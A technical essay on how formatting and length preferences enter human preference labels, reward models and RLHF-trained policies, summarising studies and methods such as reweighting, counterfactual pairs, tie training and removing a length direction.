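A team that changes its rating screen should keep the rating question the same. It should let raters practice on both versions, then randomly assign them to the old or new one and have both groups rate the same few hundred pairs of answers. Higher agreement between raters is not enough to justify the change, since the new layout may only make it easier to see which answer is longer.

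### A table that breaks in one answer

Suppose a user asks how long to boil eggs, and two models reply with tables. Model A's stored answer is:

```
| Egg | Minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Soft | 6 |
| Hard | 11 |
```

Model B adds a useful third column but leaves a cell out of the row of dashes:

```
| Egg | Minutes | Texture |
| --- | --- |
| Soft | 6 | runny yolk |
| Hard | 11 | firm yolk |
```

Under GitHub's rules for Markdown tables, the row of dashes must have as many cells as the header. pulldown-cmark's *gfm table*, a set of test cases for a renderer, includes an example in which the counts differ, and the correct output is an ordinary paragraph. Raters therefore see a neat grid from model A and something like this from model B:

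> \| Egg \| Minutes \| Texture \| \| --- \| --- \| \| Soft \| 6 \| runny yolk \| \| Hard \| 11 \| firm yolk \|

Two other renderers, flexmark and pegdown, draw a table even when the rows are mismatched. If the product uses one of these and the rating screen follows GitHub's rules, users would see a proper table where raters see a broken one.

The rater picks model A, and an ordinary record shows the win but nothing about its cause. A program that counts lines starting with a pipe finds four in each answer, so style control treats the tables as equal. The reward model receives two texts that both look like tables, with the more informative one marked as the loser. Given enough such labels, it may learn to penalize the missing cell, which would not help this product's users. With only a few, it might learn to penalize a third column.

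The failure is also hard to see in overall results. Suppose a table breaks in 5% of model B's answers, and B wins 20% of those comparisons instead of its usual 50%. Its overall win rate falls to 48.5%, a drop of about 10 rating points, which few people would investigate.

Logging the formatting in both the stored text and the finished page makes the problem easy to find. For model A, the log shows one table in each. For model B, it shows one table in the text and none on the page. An analyst who selects the mismatches from 1,000 votes on model B would find about 50 comparisons, of which model B won only 10 instead of the normal 25. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance.

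If users see the same fault in the product, the 50 labels are valid, because model B's answers would be hard for them to read too. Otherwise, the team should fix the renderer and collect those labels again. Deleting them instead would leave model B with fewer votes on questions that call for a table.

### The settings to store with every label

A team can record a good deal about each vote without keeping any private text. Copilot Arena, for example, logs the delay and length of both suggestions, their positions, the file type and a user ID. It keeps the code only if the user's privacy settings allow it.

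A chat-rating screen needs more fields, because more can differ between two raters. It should also save an image of the page for a random sample of labels, since some faults, such as a missing emoji font, leave no trace in the text. Most display settings stay the same for thousands of labels, so the team can store them once under a version number and put only that number in each record. Written out in full, the record for the egg tables might look like this:

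```
{
  "label_id": "184213",
  "rater_id": "r-0417",
  "prompt_id": "eggs-0032",
  "choice": "left",
  "seconds_to_choice": 41.8,

  "screen": {
    "settings_version": "2026-12-a",
    "renderer": "pulldown-cmark",
    "renderer_version": "(exact version)",
    "tables": "on",
    "math_marks": "backslash brackets only",
    "links": "open in new tab",
    "font": "Noto Sans, 16 px",
    "line_width_characters": 60,
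    "panel_height_lines": 40,
    "window_pixels": [1440, 900],
    "device": "laptop",
    "layout": "side by side",
    "order": "random for each rater and pair",
    "reveal": "both answers when complete",
    "buttons": "active after both endings appear"
  },

  "formatting_policy": "as users will see it",
  "formatting_instruction_id": "markdown-v3",

  "left": {
    "model": "A",
    "text_id": "a-77120",
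    "words": 6,
    "tables_in_text": 1,
    "tables_on_page": 1,
    "stray_marks_on_page": 0,
    "generation_seconds": 1.4,
    "appeared_at_seconds": 0.0,
    "ending_on_screen_at_seconds": 0.0,
    "links_clicked": 0
  },

  "right": {
    "model": "B",
    "text_id": "b-90355",
    "words": 11,
    "tables_in_text": 1,
    "tables_on_page": 0,
    "stray_marks_on_page": 15,
    "generation_seconds": 1.9,
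    "appeared_at_seconds": 0.0,
    "ending_on_screen_at_seconds": 0.0,
    "links_clicked": 0
  },

  "repeat_of_label": null,
  "page_image": "saved"
}
```

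## Choosing the question, the scale and the instructions

Two teams using the same rating screen can collect different labels if one asks "Which answer do you prefer?" and the other asks for a score from 1 to 7. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites recent work that treats labeling as a survey, in which replies depend partly on how people are asked. If that is right, a team should pilot its questions, as survey researchers do, and check whether a particular wording leads raters to give more weight to presentation.

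### Scores and direct choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of having people judge 500 pairs of short answers from one model. One group of 13 people saw answers one at a time and scored each from 1 to 7. Another 13 people saw both answers in a pair and picked the better one or "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)." The researchers then compared the higher-scored answer in each pair with the direct choice.

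The two methods disagreed on about 60% of the pairs, but most of the disagreements involved a tie:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie both times | 40.6% |
| Tie on scores, winner in direct choice | 27.5% |
| Winner on scores, tie in direct choice | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

When both methods produced a winner, they picked opposite answers about a third of the time. Different people gave the scores and the choices, so some of this gap is ordinary disagreement between people, and it doesn't show that individual raters contradict themselves. When Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's direct choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. By the same scoring, the two methods agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% + 45.0% ÷ 2). Two groups of three should agree more often than one person agrees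 with a group, so the question raters are asked may still matter, but probably much less than the 60% figure would imply.

The paper's abstract offers a possible reason for the disagreement: in one comparison, people scored the denser answer higher but favored accuracy when choosing directly. Two examples in the appendix show the opposite pattern. In one, the model was asked to write a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling," but both of its answers, a short question and a rambling story, lacked a blank. Two of three people chose the story, and one of them found the short question "kind of boring in comparison." People who scored the answers one at a time gave the story 2 and the short question 4, because the story broke more of the instructions.

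In the other example, all three people chose the more detailed summary of a video game series. When three people scored it on its own, two noticed that it merely copied the source text, and it received a lower score than the other summary. These are only anecdotes, and the data as a whole show no preference for length, since chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style sways AI judges more when they compare two answers directly or score each one separately. After a judge had preferred one of two answers, another model rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time in direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately.

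Single scores may be robust partly because they are coarse, but that can't be the whole explanation. When two answers followed a set of instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. A method that rarely separates similar answers is hard to bias, but it also hides small real differences. However, when one answer broke the instructions and had a more assertive tone, single scoring still identified the better answer about as often as before, while direct comparison became much less accurate.

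The two studies are compatible. Bansal and colleagues measured how often the methods disagree, but disagreement alone does not show which method is more accurate. Tripathi and colleagues changed only the style, so they could see which method it influenced. A direct comparison draws attention to small differences, which are often stylistic when the content is similar. The human data loosely fit this account, since scores produced more ties than direct choices (40.8% of pairs compared with 30.9%).

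Presentation can sway human raters even when they see one answer at a time, as Steyvers and colleagues showed in an experiment with longer explanations. A team should therefore keep the direct choice, which reveals small differences better, and also collect single scores on a sample of the same pairs. If heavily formatted answers win direct choices but don't get higher scores, the team should suspect a presentation effect.

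A team should also use both methods to evaluate the trained policy, because using only one can give a misleading impression of how much better one reward model is than another. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's scores and another on its direct choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the choice-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the answers singly, the gains were about 4 and 5 points.

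### Factual errors that raters let through

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted flaws in AI answers to see which ones raters would penalize. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then checked and edited them. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long, and most contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga," a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

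On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons. They could choose a tie and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the same comparisons. The table shows how many points each flaw took off the rating of a correct 100-word answer, on the usual leaderboard scale.

| Flaw | Crowd workers | Experts |
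|---|---|---|
| Half the length | −121 | −133 |
| One minor factual error | −17 | −25 |
| Several minor factual errors | −59 | −138 |
| Several major factual errors | −66 | −270 |
| Spelling mistakes | −50 | −24 |
| Bad grammar | −76 | −54 |

Among crowd workers, halving an answer's length lowered its rating almost twice as much as adding several major errors did. Based on their ratings, the long answer with major errors would beat the short correct one 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. For experts, it would win 31% of the time. Crowd workers also penalized bad grammar more than major errors, but only by ten points. The experts' ratings are less precise because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

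Short answers may deserve part of their penalty. Wu and Aji also point out that the judging criteria included level of detail, which encourages people to reward length. But neither point justifies preferring false advice to a short correct answer.

Their remedy was to ask separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language, which helped when GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4 had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones when asked for one overall verdict (1206 to 1096), but it rated the short correct answers higher when asked only about accuracy (1158 to 993). Crowd workers did not improve in the same way, and rated the long flawed answers higher even on accuracy alone (1036 to 963).

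A confident tone can also hide errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told models to answer cautiously, authoritatively or in their usual style. Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked some of the answers themselves. These figures exclude refusals:

| Style of answer | Crowd workers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
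|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the style where Hosking and colleagues found the most. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased, and they checked only about 60 answers in each style. The crowd figures also come from majority votes, so they exclude an error that only one rater in four noticed. Even so, a gap of 22 points is hard to dismiss. The crowd workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so a reminder to do so is not enough.

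Another test helps explain why separate questions may fail. Hosking and colleagues showed people some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. People marked these irrelevant answers as less factual, although there was no reason to expect more false statements in them. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression early and let it influence each judgment. If so, a rater who likes a tidy answer may also score it higher for accuracy.

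### Instructions and training

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used a simple game instead of chat answers. People compared two short routes taken by a delivery vehicle. They knew that each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. They could judge a route by the points the vehicle had earned so far or by how good its decisions were, and the two standards sometimes favored different routes.

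The researchers tried three ways of steering people toward one standard:

- **Showing the calculation.** When the screen displayed each route's value under one standard, people's choices moved clearly toward that standard, although nobody had told them to use the number.
- **Training.** Lessons and practice with feedback also had a clear effect, with ten people in each group. When people then moved to a different game, the simpler standard of counting points carried over, but the harder one did not. The researchers suspect that learning it had tired people out.
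- **Rewording the question.** With nine people per group, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift toward counting points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

In a version of the game with an element of chance, another wording significantly shifted choices toward a standard the researchers had not intended. Even small changes of wording are therefore worth piloting.

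Raters can't judge a chat answer by adding up points, so these effects may be weaker or stronger there. The experiments show that people with the same goal can choose differently when the screen, the training or the question shifts their attention. A labeling team could therefore train raters on pairs with the same content in different formats and discuss with them when the layout helps. That seems sensible, but none of these experiments tested it.

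Hosking and colleagues come closest to testing a correctness check before the overall vote. One group of raters looked for a list of errors, then gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. For almost every type of error, their scores were more closely related to the errors they had marked than were the scores of raters who had never seen the list. This was partly to be expected, because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so someone who disliked an answer could be harsher in both. A fairer test would compare both groups' scores with errors found by experts.

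### Choosing what to ask

To check correctness, teams should ask raters to mark the sentence they think is wrong. The team can then verify whether that sentence is wrong, and raters can't find a mistake at the end of an answer without reading that far. Raters also need a reliable source or knowledge of the subject. In Wu and Aji's experiment, experts penalized major errors far more heavily than crowd workers who had the same instructions.

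Raters can also mark passages they like or dislike. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators did this with long answers and chose reasons from a list. Marking and explaining passages took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. The questions were deliberately hard, so the extra time would probably be a larger share of the total for everyday chat answers. Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on the exact passages to mark.

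CH-Wang and colleagues then had a model rewrite the disliked passages and trained on the original and rewritten versions. In human comparisons, the resulting model rated 169 points above one trained on plain choices, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247. They did not test whether marking passages makes raters less sensitive to formatting. Marking might help because raters have to point to something specific, but they could also mark more passages in whichever answer looks worse.

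A tie option lets raters avoid choosing by looks when two answers are equally good in content. Suppose 30% of pairs are equally good, and raters who are forced to choose pick the more formatted answer 70% of the time. This adds 0.3 × (70% − 50%) = 6 percentage points to the formatted answers' overall share of wins. Calling those pairs ties would remove the six points. Raters can also use ties to avoid work, which may be why Bansal and colleagues asked people to use them sparingly. Nearly a third of their direct comparisons still ended in a tie.

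Instructions about length are less promising, at least for AI judges. Tripathi and colleagues told their AI judges not to let length influence them, but the smaller models still often favored the wordier of two equally good answers. People may follow such an instruction better, but it could also make them ignore useful detail. A better instruction would be "Count extra material in an answer's favor only if the user needs it."

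Raters could give a separate presentation score for which answer is easier to use, regardless of whether it is correct. Counting bold phrases can't measure this. Raters should give the score after their overall vote, because asking about layout first could make them pay more attention to it. They may still say that whichever answer they chose is easier to use, so the team should treat the score as suggestive evidence and not subtract it from the vote.

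| Change | Evidence | Test against length or formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness check before the vote | Overall scores were more closely related to errors | None |
| Separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language | Helped GPT-4 but not crowd workers | With length, crowd workers still favored long flawed answers |
| Separate presentation score | Plausible only | None |
| Marked passages | Little extra time and a better trained model | None |
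| Tie option | People use it often | None |
| Instructions on length | Smaller AI judges often favored wordier answers anyway | With wordiness, in AI judges only |
| Scoring answers singly | AI judges switched less often | With wordiness, in AI judges only |

None of these studies varied bold text, headings or lists while keeping the content fixed. The argument for using these changes to reduce formatting effects is therefore an analogy with length and tone.

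### A question sequence for one pair

A team could combine the more promising changes in three questions:

1. "Does either answer contain a mistake that could cause the user a problem? Mark the sentence." For each answer, the rater chooses "yes," "no" or "can't tell," and may look things up.
2. "Which answer would serve this user better?" The choices are A, B or "no real difference."
3. "Leaving aside whether it is correct, which answer is easier to use?" The choices are A, B or "about the same."

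The table covers every set of replies, once A and B are also swapped.

| Mistake | Better for the user | Easier to use | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can't tell" for either answer | Any reply | Any reply | No label until someone who knows the subject has rated the pair |
| In A only | B | Any reply | B wins |
| In A only | A or no difference | Any reply | No label until a second person checks the marked sentence. If it is wrong, B wins. If it is right, treat A as having no mistake and use the rows below |
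| In both or neither | No difference | Any reply | Tie |
| In both or neither | A | B or about the same | A wins |
| In both or neither | A | A | A wins, with a presentation flag |

In the earlier egg example, answer A is the plain paragraph with the correct time, and answer B is the neat list with "**2 minutes**" in bold. A rater who cooks will mark the two minutes as a mistake and choose A. A rater who has never boiled an egg may find no mistake and choose B because it is easier to use, so the label is a win for B with a presentation flag.

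The flag marks a label for checking but doesn't correct it. Many flagged labels will be right, because a better answer is often easier to use as well. To check for layout bias, the team can show a random sample of flagged pairs to two groups of new raters, one seeing both answers in the same format and the other seeing the original formatting. If the winners change much more often in the first group, layout probably decided many of the original votes.

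The second row relies on the rater's judgment, which may be wrong, for example if the rater misread a frequency. The team should therefore check a sample of the marked sentences even when the rater's replies are consistent.

Before adopting the three-question sequence, the team should compare it with a single overall question. It can randomly assign raters to either version and show both groups the same pairs, with formatting assigned at random as in the earlier experiment. To detect a drop in the formatted answer's share of wins from 55% to 50%, the team would need about 1,560 independent comparisons in each group, twice as many as for testing one group against an even split. Some pairs should contain a planted error in the more attractive answer. If the flawed answer wins as often with three questions as with one, the extra questions are not worth the raters' time.

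## Training a reward model on labels that carry a presentation preference

Asking raters better questions may reduce the presentation preference in a set of labels, but it probably won't remove it. A reward model trained on those labels will learn part of the preference, and the policy may then exaggerate it. Teams can correct for this before, during or after training, though every method has drawbacks.

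### How a feature that goes with winning earns weight

For each label, reward model training computes

loss = −log sigmoid(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. Training lowers the average loss, so it raises the scores of answers with features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, whether or not raters chose them for those features.

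Suppose a list adds w to an answer's score, and consider only pairs in which one answer has a list and the scores are otherwise equal. Training raises w for each pair the list won and lowers it for each pair the list lost. The size of each adjustment is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual result. When w is zero, every adjustment has size 0.5, so if lists won 60 of 100 pairs, w rises. As it rises, wins raise it by less and losses lower it by more, until the two cancel when the model predicts a 60% chance that the list wins, at w = log(60/40) = 0.41. A thousand labels with the same split would give the same w.

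This calculation assumes that the model has no other information. If it could measure quality perfectly and raters judged only quality, quality would account for all the wins and w would return to zero. Real reward models measure quality imperfectly, so if lists tend to accompany good answers, the presence of a list helps predict the winner.

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly with the kind of loss used for reward models. They analyze a simplified case in which the score is a weighted sum of features, and prove that an irrelevant feature generally gets weight if winning answers have more of it or if it correlates with quality. More labels from the same source do not reduce this weight.

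The weight a reward model gives to lists does little harm as long as lists remain correlated with good answers. Optimization can break that correlation, because a policy can add a list without improving anything else.

### How selection enlarges a small preference

Suppose a reward model's score is quality + 0.3 × length. Among the policy's answers to a prompt, quality and length are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The policy writes 64 answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling.

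1. The standard deviation of the score is √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.044.
2. The highest of 64 scores is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean.
3. For each standard deviation that an answer's score is above the mean, its length is on average 0.3 ÷ 1.044 = 0.287 standard deviations above the mean.
4. Selection therefore raises length by 0.287 × 2.34 = 0.67 standard deviations.

If the answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 100, the selected ones average about 267. Quality still rises by 2.24 standard deviations, close to the 2.34 possible with a perfect reward model, so a team that checks only quality would notice little wrong.

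Selection loses more of the possible gain in quality when the answers differ less in quality. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.3 instead of 1, length rises by 1.7 standard deviations, and selection achieves only 71% of the possible gain. This case is probably closer to what happens with formatting, since a policy can change its formatting more easily than its accuracy. Training also repeats the selection, so once the policy has learned to write longer answers, the next round starts from those.

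### From a few biased pairs to a biased policy

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) followed formatting preferences from labels to reward models to policies. In 49,865 human votes from Chatbot Arena, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Winning answers also had exclamation marks more often (18.5% versus 15.8%), as well as bold text and lists. GPT-4's preferences were mostly stronger than the voters', and it favored emoji and links, which the voters did not. These are raw associations, so better content could explain part of them.

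To isolate each format's effect on AI judges and reward models, the researchers removed the format from 200 answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the version with the format, counting ties as half.

| Format | GPT-4 Turbo (AI judge) | FsfairX (reward model) | ArmoRM (reward model) | OffsetBias (reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 89.5 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 77.5 |
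| List | 75.8 | 68.5 | 50.5 | 84.0 |
| Emoji | 86.8 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5 | 28.5 | 34.5 | 38.0 |

All four models strongly favored bold text but disagreed about emoji. Very small differences in the labels may be enough to produce such preferences. In FsfairX's training data, 15.4% of chosen answers and 15.9% of rejected ones contained exclamation marks, yet the model preferred the version without them in 71.5% of the test pairs.

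Zhang and colleagues then tested how few biased pairs can bias a reward model. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a dataset, then added pairs containing the same answer with and without that formatting, with the formatted version always labeled as preferred.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
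| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

So few pairs were enough because they were unusually clean. The two answers in each pair differed only in format, and no other pair in the data contradicted them. A preference in ordinary labels is noisier and would probably need a larger share of the data. The result also suggests that a small number of clean pairs could correct a bias.

The last experiment trained policies with a reward model that had learned to favor both formats. One policy went through a single round of DPO on 60,000 prompts. Another went through three rounds of 20,000 prompts each and wrote new answers for each round. A third was trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the reward model scores the policy's latest answers throughout training.

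| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

In a single round of training, all the answers come from the original policy, which almost never used bold, so there is little bold text to reward. When each round uses new answers, a small increase in bold text in one round leaves more of it to reward in the next. The three-round policy's length-controlled win rate, as scored by an AI judge, rose from 10% to 33%. Some of this may be real improvement, but the judge was a version of GPT-4, which also favors bold text.

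### Two reward models from one project

That study used artificial biased pairs, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* shows how much formatting can increase after training on ordinary human labels. Nvidia's researchers trained one reward model on English labels and another on labels for 13 other languages, then used each to train the same 70-billion-parameter policy. The table gives averages per answer on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests.

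| | Before training | With the English reward model | With the multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3,790 | 13,133 | 3,607 |
| Headings | 0.6 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Bold phrases | 5.7 | 25.3 | 5.7 |
| List items | 11.0 | 29.0 | 9.6 |

The length differences in the labels were far smaller. In the English data, chosen answers were 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones, depending on the subject, and in the multilingual data they were 4% longer. Chosen English answers averaged about 1,800 to 2,300 characters, so the policy ended up writing answers several times longer than those the raters had judged, which the reward model could score only by extrapolating.

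In one example, the prompt asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The policy trained with the English reward model supplied a tune along with a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips for composing. The researchers suggest that beginners would welcome this and that many of the raters may have been beginners. The extra material could therefore be partly useful, but a user who wanted only the tune has to search for it.

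A simple comparison of chosen and rejected answers does not predict which formatting the trained policy will use more. Chosen multilingual answers had 76% more bold phrases than rejected ones, a larger gap than in any English subset, but the policy trained on those labels used no more bold than before. The researchers attribute the policy's extra headings to a 263% gap in headings between chosen and rejected answers, which is plausible but doesn't explain why its use of bold did not also increase.

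RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles, is better at detecting a presentation preference. The English reward model scored a concise correct answer above a concise incorrect one 85% of the time, but only 60% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. The multilingual model's rate fell only from 85% to 78%. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the two sets of labels differed in language, prompts and the company that managed the raters.

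### Reward models and people on the same pairs

A reward model that scores lists higher is not necessarily wrong, since people may prefer them too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) directly compared model and human preferences for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set, when only one answer was structured as a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. By the earlier calculation, a model with no other features would give lists a weight of log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64.

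The researchers then made counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids confusing the feature with other changes introduced by rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

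Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists. The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. The human rate is much higher than the 57% in Soumik's small check, partly because a majority vote makes preferences look stronger. If each person chose the list 80% of the time, a majority of three would choose it about 90% of the time. The rewrites may also have differed in wording.

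For lists, then, the reward models had mostly learned what raters like, so a team that tunes its reward model to match human choices will keep any presentation bias its raters have.

### Balancing the labels

One correction is to delete every pair that contains the format. When Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists, they lost 57% of their pairs. The reward model's preference for bold fell from 89% to 49%, and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 52.5%. But its accuracy also dropped on all four parts of RewardBench, a general test of reward models. On the hard chat questions, accuracy fell from 71% to 64%.

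Reweighting keeps all the data. If lists won 60 of 100 pairs, counting each of the 40 losses 1.5 times makes the two sides equal, and the reward model's weight for lists falls to zero. But if 55 of those wins were justified because lists made the answers clearer, the model's reward for a useful format is now too low.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning in Practice* that the longer answer won 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. They estimate how each training pair affects a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, then reweight the pairs and retrain the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. It fell by 14.0 points on the easy pairs, in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style.

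The original reward model had partly relied on style, which helped on the easy pairs and hurt on the hard ones, so some loss on the easy pairs is expected. Overall accuracy barely changed. RewardBench 2 is a fairer test of general accuracy, because the weights were designed to change results on RM-Bench. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

Teams with large budgets can instead curate their data. Wang and colleagues describe a project that selected 26 million of 40 million pairs and produced reward models much less sensitive to length and formatting. Few teams could afford that many human labels.

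### Subtracting a length penalty

A length penalty is simpler and requires no retraining of the reward model:

adjusted score = score − λ × length

In the best-of-64 example, setting λ to 0.3 removes the bias exactly. In practice, the right λ varies between prompts. Suppose the reward model adds 0.6 × length for simple factual questions and nothing for programming questions. A penalty of 0.3 then leaves half the bias for the factual questions and creates a bias against length for the programming ones. Selecting the best of 64 programming answers would shorten them by 0.67 standard deviations. The French votes suggest this is a real problem, because extra length was far more strongly associated with winning among short answers than among long ones.

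Overcorrection also occurs when teams curate the labels. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with a concise correct answer, a padded correct answer and an incorrect one. The padded answers averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the concise ones and 184 for the incorrect ones. An older model strongly preferred the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, leaned toward the concise answers and preferred the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was padded.

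The extra words in this test were unnecessary. But a reward model that penalizes length would probably also give a lower score to a long answer when the question requires one, such as a complete recipe for a three-course meal.

### Separating quality from format

Zhang and colleagues also tried splitting the reward model's score into two parts, a method other researchers had developed for length:

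1. The model produces a quality score and a format score for each answer.
2. Training uses the sum of the two scores to predict which answer the rater chose.
3. A second loss penalizes any correlation between the quality score and the number of list items or bold phrases, and rewards a correlation between the format score and that number.
4. After training, the team uses the quality score and discards the format score.

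With both formats treated this way, the preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5%, and the preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same or improved, except for a one-point drop on easy chat questions.

The correlation was unstable at first for rare formats such as bold text, because training processes answers in small batches and many batches contained no bold text. With the lighter of two settings for the second loss, accuracy on easy chat questions fell from 98% to 84%. Grouping the pairs that contained bold text into the same batches restored accuracy to 98%.

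Like style control, the method can remove real quality along with the bias. RewardBench can't detect this loss because the researchers removed the test pairs in which only one answer contained the format.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

A team can leave the score unconstrained and add labels that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used a model to rewrite each rejected answer to include it. They added pairs in which the original chosen answer was preferred to the rewrite, then continued training the reward model.

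The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

The researchers attribute these two increases to overcorrection, because the models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did. Overcorrection is likely because the feature always appears in the losing answer of each new pair, so the model learns to penalize it instead of ignoring it. The method therefore suits only features that a reward model clearly overvalues.

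### Adding ties

Moya and colleagues propose pairs that teach the model to ignore a feature. A tie consists of two equally good answers that differ in the feature, with the winner assigned at random. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)]

where m is the difference between the two scores. This loss is lowest when m is zero. In the earlier example, lists won 60 of 100 pairs and earned a weight of 0.41. Adding 100 ties brings the totals to 110 wins and 90 losses, and the weight falls to log(110/90) = 0.20. With 300 ties, it falls to 0.10. Because the two answers in a tie are equally good, ties don't directly reduce the weight on quality.

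The researchers tested this with a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant features such as lobby size were correlated with quality in the training data. Without ties, accuracy was 92% on similar data, 74% when that correlation was removed, and 64% when it was reversed. With ties, it was 92%, 83% and 87%. However, the researchers had designed the data and knew which features were irrelevant. They describe finding ties at scale as an open problem.

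Formatting is one of the easier cases for tie training, because a program can turn an answer into a list without changing a word. But the same words can be more useful in one format than in another. If a list helps a cook find the next step, labeling the list and the original as a tie trains the reward model to ignore a real advantage. A team should first test whether the format helps readers, as in the experiment with planted errors. A reply in the discussion of the forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* similarly acknowledges that ties can't correct errors in a team's judgment that two answers are equal.

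Teams may also have ties from their own raters, which they often discard. HelpSteer3's researchers, for example, released pairs with an average preference of zero but did not train on them. But if raters favor lists and still call a tie between an answer with a list and one without, the answer without the list may have had better content.

Ties also add training time. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by running the model on all the candidate ties and keeping only those with the largest score differences, since a tie whose answers already get equal scores teaches the model nothing. In the paper's experiments, selected ties achieved reductions similar to those from randomly chosen ties, with fewer of them. With real answers, however, a large score difference can also mean that one answer is better, so a person should check a sample of the selected ties.

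When a format doesn't help readers, ties seem a better first choice than counterfactual pairs because they train the reward model to give the format no weight rather than to penalize it.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Just before it computes a score, the model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. Their method changes this list:

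1. Collect long and short correct answers to the same questions.
2. Average h over the long answers and over the short ones.
3. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, that roughly represents length.
4. For every new answer, replace h with h − (p · h) p, which removes the part that lies along p, and compute the score from what remains.

In best-of-64 selection, the average strength of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. A general length correction from earlier work did worse. The selected answers to mathematics problems became more accurate, rising from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also reduced the newer models' bias against length, which a length penalty would have made worse.

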